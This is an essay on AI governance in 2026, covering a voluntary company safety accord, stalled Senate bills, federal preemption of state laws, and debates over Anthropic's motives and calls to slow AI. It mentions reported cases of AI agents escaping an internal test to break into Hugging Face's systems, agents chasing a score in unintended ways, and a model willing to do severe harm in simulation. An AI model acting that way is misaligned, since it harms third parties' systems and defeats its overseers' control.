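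Officials also distrust Anthropic, the company that asks most loudly for rules. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's movement. In October 2025, Sacks responded to an essay by Clark and accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. The accusation fits oddly with a policy that relies on Anthropic's word. If true, it is a good reason to read Anthropic's proposals carefully, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI or xAI would keep a promise.

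Supporters of the accord can also argue that companies can make promises faster than governments can pass laws. Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so an imperfect promise now may be more useful than a good law in 2030. The companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's September essay. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models began more than four years later, in August 2025. A treaty with China would probably take even longer.

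The comparison favors the accord because it sets the date of signing against the date when legal duties began. The accord has no deadlines, so nobody can say when it will take effect in the way those duties did. METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices just over two weeks after the signing, but this can't be credited to the accord because Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators. The accord may have more effect on companies that had made no such promise.

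Politics probably mattered as well. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Elections were five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee supporting Trump, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. The donations don't show that anyone bought the policy, since Trump has his own reasons to favour fast growth, but they make it harder for him to claim he extracted the accord from a reluctant industry.

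### When do companies break promises?

Breaking a promise can hurt a company's reputation with customers, staff and officials even when there is no penalty. That harm stays roughly the same from month to month, but the disadvantage of keeping the promise depends on what rivals are doing.

A company may keep a voluntary promise in quiet periods but break it when rivals are rushing to release models, which is when the promise matters more. In an invented example, breaking a promise to wait for an audit would cost a company $200 million in lost goodwill. In a quiet month, a two-week wait would cost it $50 million in sales, so it waits. When a rival is about to launch a better model, the same wait would cost $500 million, so it doesn't. A regulator would then need an expected fine of more than $300 million to make the company wait.

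The record of earlier promises partly fits this pattern. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised President Biden to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, and to report publicly on what the models could do. In March 2025, during a run of rival launches, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it. Google called the first version experimental, which is a partial defence, but anyone could use it.

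At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including xAI promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would update the draft within three months, but the update took about six months.

In its best-known promise, made in July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but nobody disputes that OpenAI disbanded the team.

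These cases show that companies under pressure didn't fully keep their promises, but they don't prove that competition was the cause every time. xAI may simply have been disorganised. Companies have also kept many of their promises, and most of the leading ones adopted frontier safety policies before any law required them to.

But those policies also show how slowly intentions can turn into duties. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists three policies that include an intention to "explore" accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by outsiders or boards. A year and a half later, outside audits and board oversight were the accord's main new promises.

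Basu notes the awkward timing of a *New York Times* report, published during Altman's speech on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its agents first broke into anyone else's systems. In the accord's terms, people inside the company had noticed a problem and the managers had not fixed it. The board committee is supposed to deal with such failures, but it can act only on warnings that reach it.

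There is a good case for starting with rules that nobody can enforce, which lawyers call "soft law", because companies can try a practice, find out what works, and give legislators something tested to copy. SB 53 built on the safety frameworks that companies had been writing voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* accepts soft law as a first stage but warns that treating it as permanent would produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

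On that view, the accord is useful if somebody learns from it. If auditors' findings stay private, legislators can't tell which controls work, and companies can't tell whether their rivals are keeping their word. The accord then does little to build the trust that would make a joint slowdown possible.

The accord is public, but Washington had already tried a voluntary framework that it kept private. Officials agreed that framework, which covers frontier models, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy. Their reaction is understandable, since a company can't follow rules it hasn't read.

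### What happened in the Senate?

By mid-September, members of Congress had several proposals for regulating AI. John Kennedy, a Republican, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own safety bill. None of the three proposals had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

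A separate group of negotiators wrote the most ambitious draft, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. AI companies would have had a duty of care, so they could be liable for harm they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, and the government could have blocked unsafe models. This is close to what Amodei had proposed in June. In return for these rules, the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

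Ten days later, another group of senators proposed requiring certain AI companies to disclose more, with the Federal Trade Commission enforcing the requirement. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) first reported the proposal. Three weeks after the senators made it, Clark asked in Bangkok for mandatory transparency, which their proposal might provide.

The obvious obstacle to a law was time. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), Everett and Gold judged on 16 September that the chance of passing one before the midterm elections was essentially gone. By the morning of 29 September, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether negotiators could even introduce a bill before the elections. That report came out hours before the companies signed the accord at the White House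 lunch, so the accord didn't cause the stall. But the accord may have made it easier to leave the talks stalled, because senators who preferred not to legislate could now say that the companies were dealing with the problem.

In the same week, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to get a bill through the Senate that would reportedly have made AI safety reviews mandatory, but one Republican's objection stopped it. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that two of Warner's other bills passed, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

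One senator can block a bill this way because the Senate passes many minor bills by unanimous consent, without a debate or a recorded vote, as long as nobody objects. The procedure works well for matters like customer service at the tax agency, but hardly any important and disputed law could pass that way. Warner had no scheduled vote and took the only quick route available, so the objection doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill. To get a regular vote, he would normally need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, including at least a dozen or so Republicans.

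### Who may override the states?

Agreement between the parties on a federal law is difficult partly because many Democrats want national safety rules, while many Republicans and much of the industry mainly want a single set of rules instead of a different set in each state.

A federal law can set a floor that companies everywhere must meet, while letting California require more, or it can set a ceiling that overrides California's stricter rules. A weak ceiling could leave frontier companies with fewer duties than they have now, even though Congress would have passed its first AI safety law.

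Republicans have been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Party leaders tried again with new wording in November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). When that failed too, Trump issued an executive order in December that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

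In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in the House that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. At one new model every four months, the three years would cover nine generations of models.

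OpenAI suggested a compromise that same week. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's "reverse federalism" would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Companies would get a single set of rules that built on those laws. SB 53 has already needed fixing once, so much would still depend on whether states could add to the federal rules later.

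The administration argues against state AI laws on the grounds that fifty different systems would slow companies down. That concern is reasonable, but it supports passing a federal law. Because the administration also declines to support national rules, it can rely only on companies' voluntary promises.

### The government can act when it wants to

The Trump administration has not always relied on voluntary measures. In June it made Anthropic temporarily block foreign access to Fable 5. It has also restricted exports of AI chips, at some cost to Nvidia.

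Both measures keep American technology away from foreigners. This is probably partly because officials have strong legal powers over exports but much weaker ones over what a company does in its own data centre in California. It also reflects the administration's greatest fear, which is that a rival state will get a powerful model. Blocking foreign customers prevents that, but it would not have stopped agents that broke out of a test in the United States.

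The June order weakens the claim that Washington objects on principle to interfering with frontier companies. A company that signed the accord still doesn't know when officials might cut off its customers, what evidence they would need or how it could appeal. Sudden orders of this kind may well be harder to plan for than a published rule. An official who can restrict a model without a published standard has at least as much power as a licensing agency, which Sacks worries would have too much.

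### From October to early December

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name an official to lead AI policy. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members. Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge suggests that the government sees AI mainly as a national security matter. Clayton can brief the president on what frontier models can do, but leading the force doesn't by itself give him power to fine a company or hold back a model's release.

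Amodei told reporters at the White House that the accord was only "a start", and in November he published his five principles for legislation. By early December Congress had not made the accord's promises binding. To do so, it would have to settle most of the questions the signatories left open, including which companies must comply, by when, who picks the auditor and what happens after a bad report.

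On 29 November Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since Trump's order of December 2025. The group has a strong legal point, because federal law prevails over state law under the Constitution, but Congress makes federal law. A president can sue states or withhold some money, and an agency can override state rules only if Congress has given it that authority. SB 53 is therefore still in force, and New York's law is due to take effect in January.

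The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections on 3 November may matter more for oversight than for legislation. The party that controls a chamber of Congress also controls its committees, which can call chief executives to testify and demand documents, including audit reports that the accord lets companies keep private. Passing a law is harder, because Trump can veto it and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January lapses, so Warner, Hawley and Blumenthal would have to introduce theirs again.

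## Is the call self-interested, and does it go far enough?

Clark's critics make two nearly opposite complaints. David Sacks and other opponents of regulation say Anthropic plays up the dangers of AI because new rules would hurt its competitors, or because the warnings make its products sound powerful. Others, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, believe the warnings and ask why Anthropic keeps building the technology it warns about.

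### What Clark said before the autumn

In July 2023 Clark told the United Nations Security Council that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors". The quotation comes from his written text, *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), which differs from the spoken version by about 20 words, but the United Nations summary of the meeting also quotes the sentence. He said almost the same thing in Bangkok, where he remarked that companies can't be the only ones making decisions.

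In 2023 Clark mainly wanted testing. There was no agreed way to measure what a model could do, so governments couldn't hold developers to account. Without investment in testing, Clark said, the world risked "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two years later Sacks accused Clark's own company of pursuing regulatory capture.

In January 2024 Clark told Axios that "having government regulation is essential". He gave an openly commercial reason, that a bad accident or misuse would set the industry back decades, "and we can't afford that". In the same interview he criticized attempts to design "perfect, intricate regulatory regimes" when Washington was starting from close to zero. He preferred to fund standards and testing first, and to give people a legal right to know when they are talking to an AI system.

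He voiced a similar doubt in his newsletter in early 2025. He wrote that powerful AI might arrive very soon, but that he worried about basing policy on that assumption in case it proved wrong. He listed the modest measures he had supported so far, such as outside testing and better security at AI companies, and asked whether they would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. His answer was "almost certainly not". In context, his worry is closer to an argument for regulation, though some critics have quoted it as an argument against.

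By June 2026 he was asking for more. He told the hosts of Odd Lots that the law should eventually require disclosure, and that Anthropic had proposed outside testing of models for abilities relevant to national security. He also wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, which he thought would be justified if, for example, dangerous behaviour became a hundred times more common with every new system. "We haven't encountered that situation today", he said. He said this on 17 June, three weeks before OpenAI started the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so his more urgent tone in the autumn followed new evidence.

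In that interview, a host asked whether companies would still care about safety with so much money at stake, and Clark replied, "I don't think this is that big of a trade-off". He compared AI to cars, which can be both fast and safe. If safety sold as well as his answer suggests, companies would hardly need an agreement to provide it, yet by September he was calling a slowdown a collective action problem. The two statements are compatible if customers pay for a reliable product but not for a delayed one, a distinction Clark didn't make on the podcast.

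Otherwise, he has consistently wanted governments involved, put testing and disclosure first, and asked for stronger measures as the models improved. Someone who took up the cause only to help a stock market listing would not have this record.

### The quarrel with Sacks

The dispute began with a speech that Clark gave in Berkeley and published on 13 October 2025. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) opens with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, Clark said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was "deeply afraid".

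His main example was a boat in a video game. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, wrote about an agent they had trained by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle through the same high-value barrel, hitting walls and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Clark thinks a chatbot has the same problem when its developer trains it with a score that only roughly tracks helpfulness. The example looks well chosen after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents also pursued a score in ways nobody intended.

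Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

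Clark certainly meant to frighten his audience a little, but he proposed hardly any regulation in the speech. He urged people anxious about jobs to "force us to share economic data", and people anxious about misaligned systems to make companies publish details about those systems. He made a similar suggestion about mental health and child safety. All three measures would bind Anthropic, and a small competitor could comply with any of them fairly cheaply.

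Clark's remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" helps Sacks most, because a suspicious reader could take it as a plan to exploit public fear. But Clark then asked for a disclosure system before the crisis came, so that the response would be better informed, which suggests he did not hope to profit from panic.

### Do Anthropic's proposals burden its rivals?

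If Sacks is right, Anthropic should support rules that cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic, and resist exemptions for small companies. Its record on particular laws mostly contradicts that prediction.

| Law or bill | What Anthropic did | Does it fit the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for weaker enforcement before any harm occurs, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | No, a company seeking barriers would have wanted the stricter version |
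| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | Partly, since the ban would have blocked rules of every kind |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Clark called the bill too broad and said it might hurt smaller companies | No |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Supported it, with an exemption for companies below $500 million in revenue | No |

Amodei answered Sacks a week after the quarrel began. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) says that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the SB 53 exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the exemption's threshold, so the law covered it. The law also covered Google and Meta, which are much richer than Anthropic and can easily afford the paperwork.

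The record on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act supports a different complaint, that Anthropic favors regulation in general more than it favors specific bills. In 2024 Anthropic wanted companies to be held responsible mainly for harm that had already happened. By 2026 Amodei wanted officials to be able to stop a training run. He says the dangers had become clearer in the meantime, and they had. But a legislator who sponsored a strict bill in 2024 could fairly say that Anthropic's support would have been more useful then.

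In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC*, the company broke with its rivals by pushing for safety rules, and the administration sees it as slowing the US in its race with China. If Anthropic wanted favourable treatment from the government, it could have found an easier way to get it.

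Even with an exemption, a company can capture regulation in a subtler way, by asking lawmakers to require what it already does. Anthropic published a safety framework years before SB 53 made one compulsory, so complying cost it almost nothing, while a competitor without a framework had to write one. The advantage was tiny, because a frontier company can write such a document at very little cost. It could be much larger if a law required a kind of test that one company had spent years developing.

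The exemption also helps a start-up only while it is small. A company that grows into a serious competitor becomes subject to the full set of duties at about the time it starts to threaten Anthropic. That is probably unavoidable in any law that targets the most capable models, but it means the exemption doesn't fully answer Sacks.

He renewed the charge in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker's account is hearsay, so it is weak evidence. Kahn reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman called it "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't addressed it himself. In his reply, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller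 ones an advantage, but he conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it needs.

In the same post, Amodei supports the proposal Sacks has most reason to worry about, an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, as Ma (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. FINRA is a private organisation, funded by American stockbrokers, that polices them under government supervision. If frontier companies paid for a similar body and lent it their experts, they could influence the tests that every newcomer had to pass. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping company staff off the board and publishing the tests.

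The effect of a speed limit depends even more on the wording. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest rival, and a law makes companies wait two months before using a much better model in their research. If "better" means better than anything else on the market, only Anthropic has to wait, and it could lose most of its lead. If it means better than the company's own last model, both companies have to wait, and Anthropic stays two months ahead. The second version is safer because it slows everyone, but it also protects whoever is in front, so a sincere safety advocate and a company defending its lead would both ask for it.

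### Did the warnings help to sell shares?

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing at the start of June 2026, and days later it published Clark and Favaro's post about slowing down. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentioned the two events together, along with an old accusation of "doom marketing", that Anthropic advertises its products by calling them dangerously good. The shares began trading on 19 November. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company had sold about $81 billion worth at $83 each.

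Clark had been giving warnings since at least 2023, so the listing can't have caused them, although the timing looks bad. A stronger charge is that Anthropic has needed investors throughout its existence, and that talk of enormously powerful technology always helps to attract them. When Clark told a Berkeley audience in 2025 that he expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought, the prediction served as both a warning and a sales pitch.

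Ma writes that Amodei, who had predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, toned this down before Anthropic's listing and began to describe AI as a multiplier of what people produce. Altman changed his message in a similar way while OpenAI was preparing its own listing. If the warnings were marketing, Anthropic should have emphasized them more as the listing approached, and they should have flattered its products. The prospect of selling shares may well have affected what executives said, but it seems to have made them more optimistic about jobs and no more pessimistic about anything else.

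The safety disclosures are mixed evidence of self-interest. A model that can break into companies sounds powerful, and that may have impressed some investors. It's harder to see the marketing value of admitting how often Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm in a simulation, or that Anthropic's first explanation had been wrong, because most of the company's revenue comes from businesses that need to trust the agents they let into their systems.

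Baker complained that Amodei's warnings turn the public against AI and make it harder to build data centres. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the warnings are doom marketing. Both complaints could be true if the warnings help Anthropic and hurt the rest of the industry, but Anthropic would still be hurt to some extent because it needs data centres too.

Asking for a slowdown that depends on everyone else joining also costs Anthropic little. Suppose that a global pause would cut Anthropic's value by 30%, and that investors see a 5% chance of one. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%, or about $14 billion for a company worth $965 billion. A share price can move by more than 1.5% in an ordinary day's trading. Anthropic could easily gain $14 billion from a reputation for honesty. Conditional promises are therefore weak evidence of motive, and the costs Anthropic accepted without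 waiting for others are stronger evidence.

Anthropic has made several commercial sacrifices. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, and OpenAI's ChatGPT took the market that November. It gave up sales to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei says cost it significant revenue in the short term. In the spring of 2026 it restricted Mythos. None of this visibly damaged the business, whose annualized revenue rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to $65 billion in August 2026. These decisions therefore show that Anthropic will give up some money for its stated principles, but not what it would do if such sacrifices threatened its survival.

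Anthropic announced its largest sacrifice so far, a delay to its next model's pre-training, on 30 November, 11 days after its listing. A company that cared only about its share price would not have announced a delay so soon after listing, when public shareholders could sell, although a cynic would say that Anthropic waited until it had the investors' money. The shares didn't suffer much, if at all. Fortune reported that they stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December.

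### What did Anthropic release in the meantime?

Anthropic kept releasing models while it called for a slower pace. It launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, five days after the post by Clark and Favaro. In November, two months after Amodei's first essay on pacing, it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A month earlier, Clark had told his audience in Bangkok that the best score was 67.7%. The two figures may come from different test conditions, but Anthropic was clearly still advancing the state of the art.

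This isn't strictly hypocrisy, because Clark and Amodei asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone, and a person can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. Some of these releases also came from training that began long before September. But each new model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry, so Anthropic's releases work against the slowdown it wants. Delaying the pre-training run is the first decision that should affect the models themselves, and its results won't be visible until well into 2027.

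### Clark's money and his responsibility

Clark is a billionaire because of his shares in Anthropic. At the May valuation, a 10% fall in the company's value would cost a founder nearly $1 billion for each 1% they owned. Amodei wrote in January that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, because 20% of several billion dollars is still a fortune, and a founder may care about having more to give away.

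When Clark published his Bangkok lecture, he described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen. He also says he is trying "to be clear about my own culpability", an effort he calls a permanent work in progress (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark, 2026). "Culpability" is an unusual word for an executive to choose a month before a listing. He didn't say what he thinks he is culpable for, or what he would have to do about it.

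None of this settles whether Clark is right. OpenAI disclosed that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR's staff read the transcripts, so the evidence for the attack would stand even if Clark cared only about money. The same is true of the game theory of a race and the gaps in SB 53.

Motive matters more when outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for something. The company redacted much of the evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its research, and a large speed-up both supports its warnings and impresses investors. Readers have reason to trust its claim about the speed-up only about as far as METR was able to check it. Motive also matters in the details of legislation, where a small change in wording can protect a company's lead, and in judging promises, because outsiders have to guess whether Anthropic would keep them under pressure.

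### Should people who see the danger leave?

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, makes the opposite criticism. On 23 September he told the Security Council, where Clark had spoken three years before, that AI companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks and have no convincing technical solutions, and yet "they say they are locked in a race" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He treats the race as something the companies are doing, while Clark tends to treat it as a situation they are in.

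Two weeks later, Bengio addressed employees of frontier AI companies in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), written to researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could carry on with research he loved. The arrival of ChatGPT made it impossible for him to keep playing them down.

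Bengio's confession is also evidence that someone can be completely sincere and still reason badly when the conclusion affects their life's work. If that happened to him, it could certainly happen to people at Anthropic who believe the world is safer because they are there. Clark's record gives me little reason to doubt his sincerity, but that doesn't protect him from reasoning badly in the same way.

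Coxon had already resigned in September, and Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the one at OpenAI partly through luck. He was about to join METR, which soon afterwards placed staff inside Anthropic, so people who leave a company can still have some influence over it.

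The difficulty with Bengio's appeal is that the employees most likely to follow it are the ones working on safety, while a company slows down if it loses the people who make its models more capable. If 20 of a company's 100 safety researchers leave and its capability teams stay, the next model arrives just as soon and fewer people examine it. Anthropic's own researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident and showed that the company's first account was too favorable to the model, which nobody outside the company could have done in the summer.

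People who stay can also achieve very little, as when OpenAI's leaders reportedly dismissed internal warnings before the July attack. A resignation can have effects that a memo doesn't. Coxon's posts reached more people overnight than Clark's newsletter is ever likely to. Whether to resign probably depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable and thinks this is dangerous has a strong reason to stop, while someone who can find and publish a model's faults has a reason to stay for as long as the company listens, and to decide in advance what would show that it had stopped.

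### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

A harsher version of the criticism concerns events before Anthropic existed. Several of its founders led the work at OpenAI that showed how reliably language models improve with more data and computing power. The journalist Karen Hao describes in *Empire of AI* (2025) how Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, although some colleagues argued for smaller steps. He reasoned that OpenAI should get ahead quickly and then be slow to release the model, to allow time for safety work. GPT-3 alerted researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to the potential of large language models, and the success of ChatGPT later persuaded their managers.

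In his Berkeley speech, Clark remembered walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei, feeling that they could see around a corner, and being "a little frightened". They went ahead with the work, and in 2021 they co-founded Anthropic, which also trains frontier models.

The usual defence, that somebody else would have done it, is fairly weak for 2019. By Hao's account, Google's executives resisted spending heavily on large language models until ChatGPT forced them to, so without OpenAI the field might have done so years later. The defence is much stronger for 2026, since several companies in at least two countries could carry on without Anthropic. Anthropic's founders helped create the conditions that make it stronger, which is a reason to think less of their early decisions. But it doesn't follow that closing Anthropic today would make anyone safer.

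Amodei set out the company's reply in his November essay. He thinks the risk from AI depends on how people build it, so a careful developer can lower the risk for everyone by setting an example that others feel pressure to copy. This "race to the top", he writes, doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He admits the example has more influence if the leading company sets it, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

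On this account, whether Anthropic does more good than harm depends on how much its competition raises the risk of disaster and how much its example lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk would be 10% without Anthropic and that the extra competition raises it to 12%. If Anthropic's example then cuts the risk by a third, it falls to 8%, and the world is better off. If the example cuts it by only a tenth, the risk is 10.8%, and Anthropic has made things worse. Anthropic's critics and founders disagree about both effects, and nobody has measured either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies after Anthropic did, which is some evidence of copying. There is also good evidence that Anthropic is a formidable competitor.

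Amodei adds that a company which abstains leaves the field to others, including authoritarian states, and that he believes safe AI is possible. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", he writes. He doesn't say what would change his mind. Clark came closer to naming something on the podcast, when he described dangerous behaviour that grows a hundredfold with each system. He offered this as an illustration, and it would be a very late trigger for stopping. Behaviour that appears in one run out of 10,000 would appear in one out of 100 in the next model and in every run of the model after that. Anthropic would have to stop after the first jump, before it could tell whether there was a pattern.

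The promise to stop most needs improvement here, because an outsider can't check a belief. If Anthropic published in advance a list of findings that would lead it to halt training whatever its rivals did, METR could check for them.

### Is slowing AI the wrong priority?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan say they think the argument over speed distracts from the more useful task of reforming institutions. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

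Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier taken a calmer view, arguing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people can stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". The November essay asks for more than that, and its authors now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that this must lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

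Resilience means that society can withstand harm and recover from it. In the July attack, for example, the agents got into Hugging Face with credentials that somebody had left exposed online. If companies routinely found and cancelled such credentials, they would be safer from OpenAI's agents, from a Chinese open-weight model and from human criminals. They could do this without a treaty and without trusting one another. These measures would be worth having even if Clark's fears turned out to be exaggerated, which is what he was looking for in his 2025 newsletter when he listed policies that nobody would regret.

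The weak point is the claim that human organisations set the pace. It is persuasive for jobs and economic growth, because a hospital or a bank takes years to change how it works. It is much less persuasive for the kind of accident that prompted the call for a slowdown, because such an accident can happen before society adapts. In July, OpenAI's agents went from an internal test to other companies' servers.

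Resilience also takes time to build. Software companies need months or years to repair old systems. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have jointly supported better screening of gene synthesis orders as a defence against biological weapons, but this will need suppliers in many countries to take part. If models improve faster than defenders can make these changes, defenders fall further behind each year, and slower AI development would help them as much as it would help alignment researchers. Governments could start on the repairs now, while they are still debating the pace of development.
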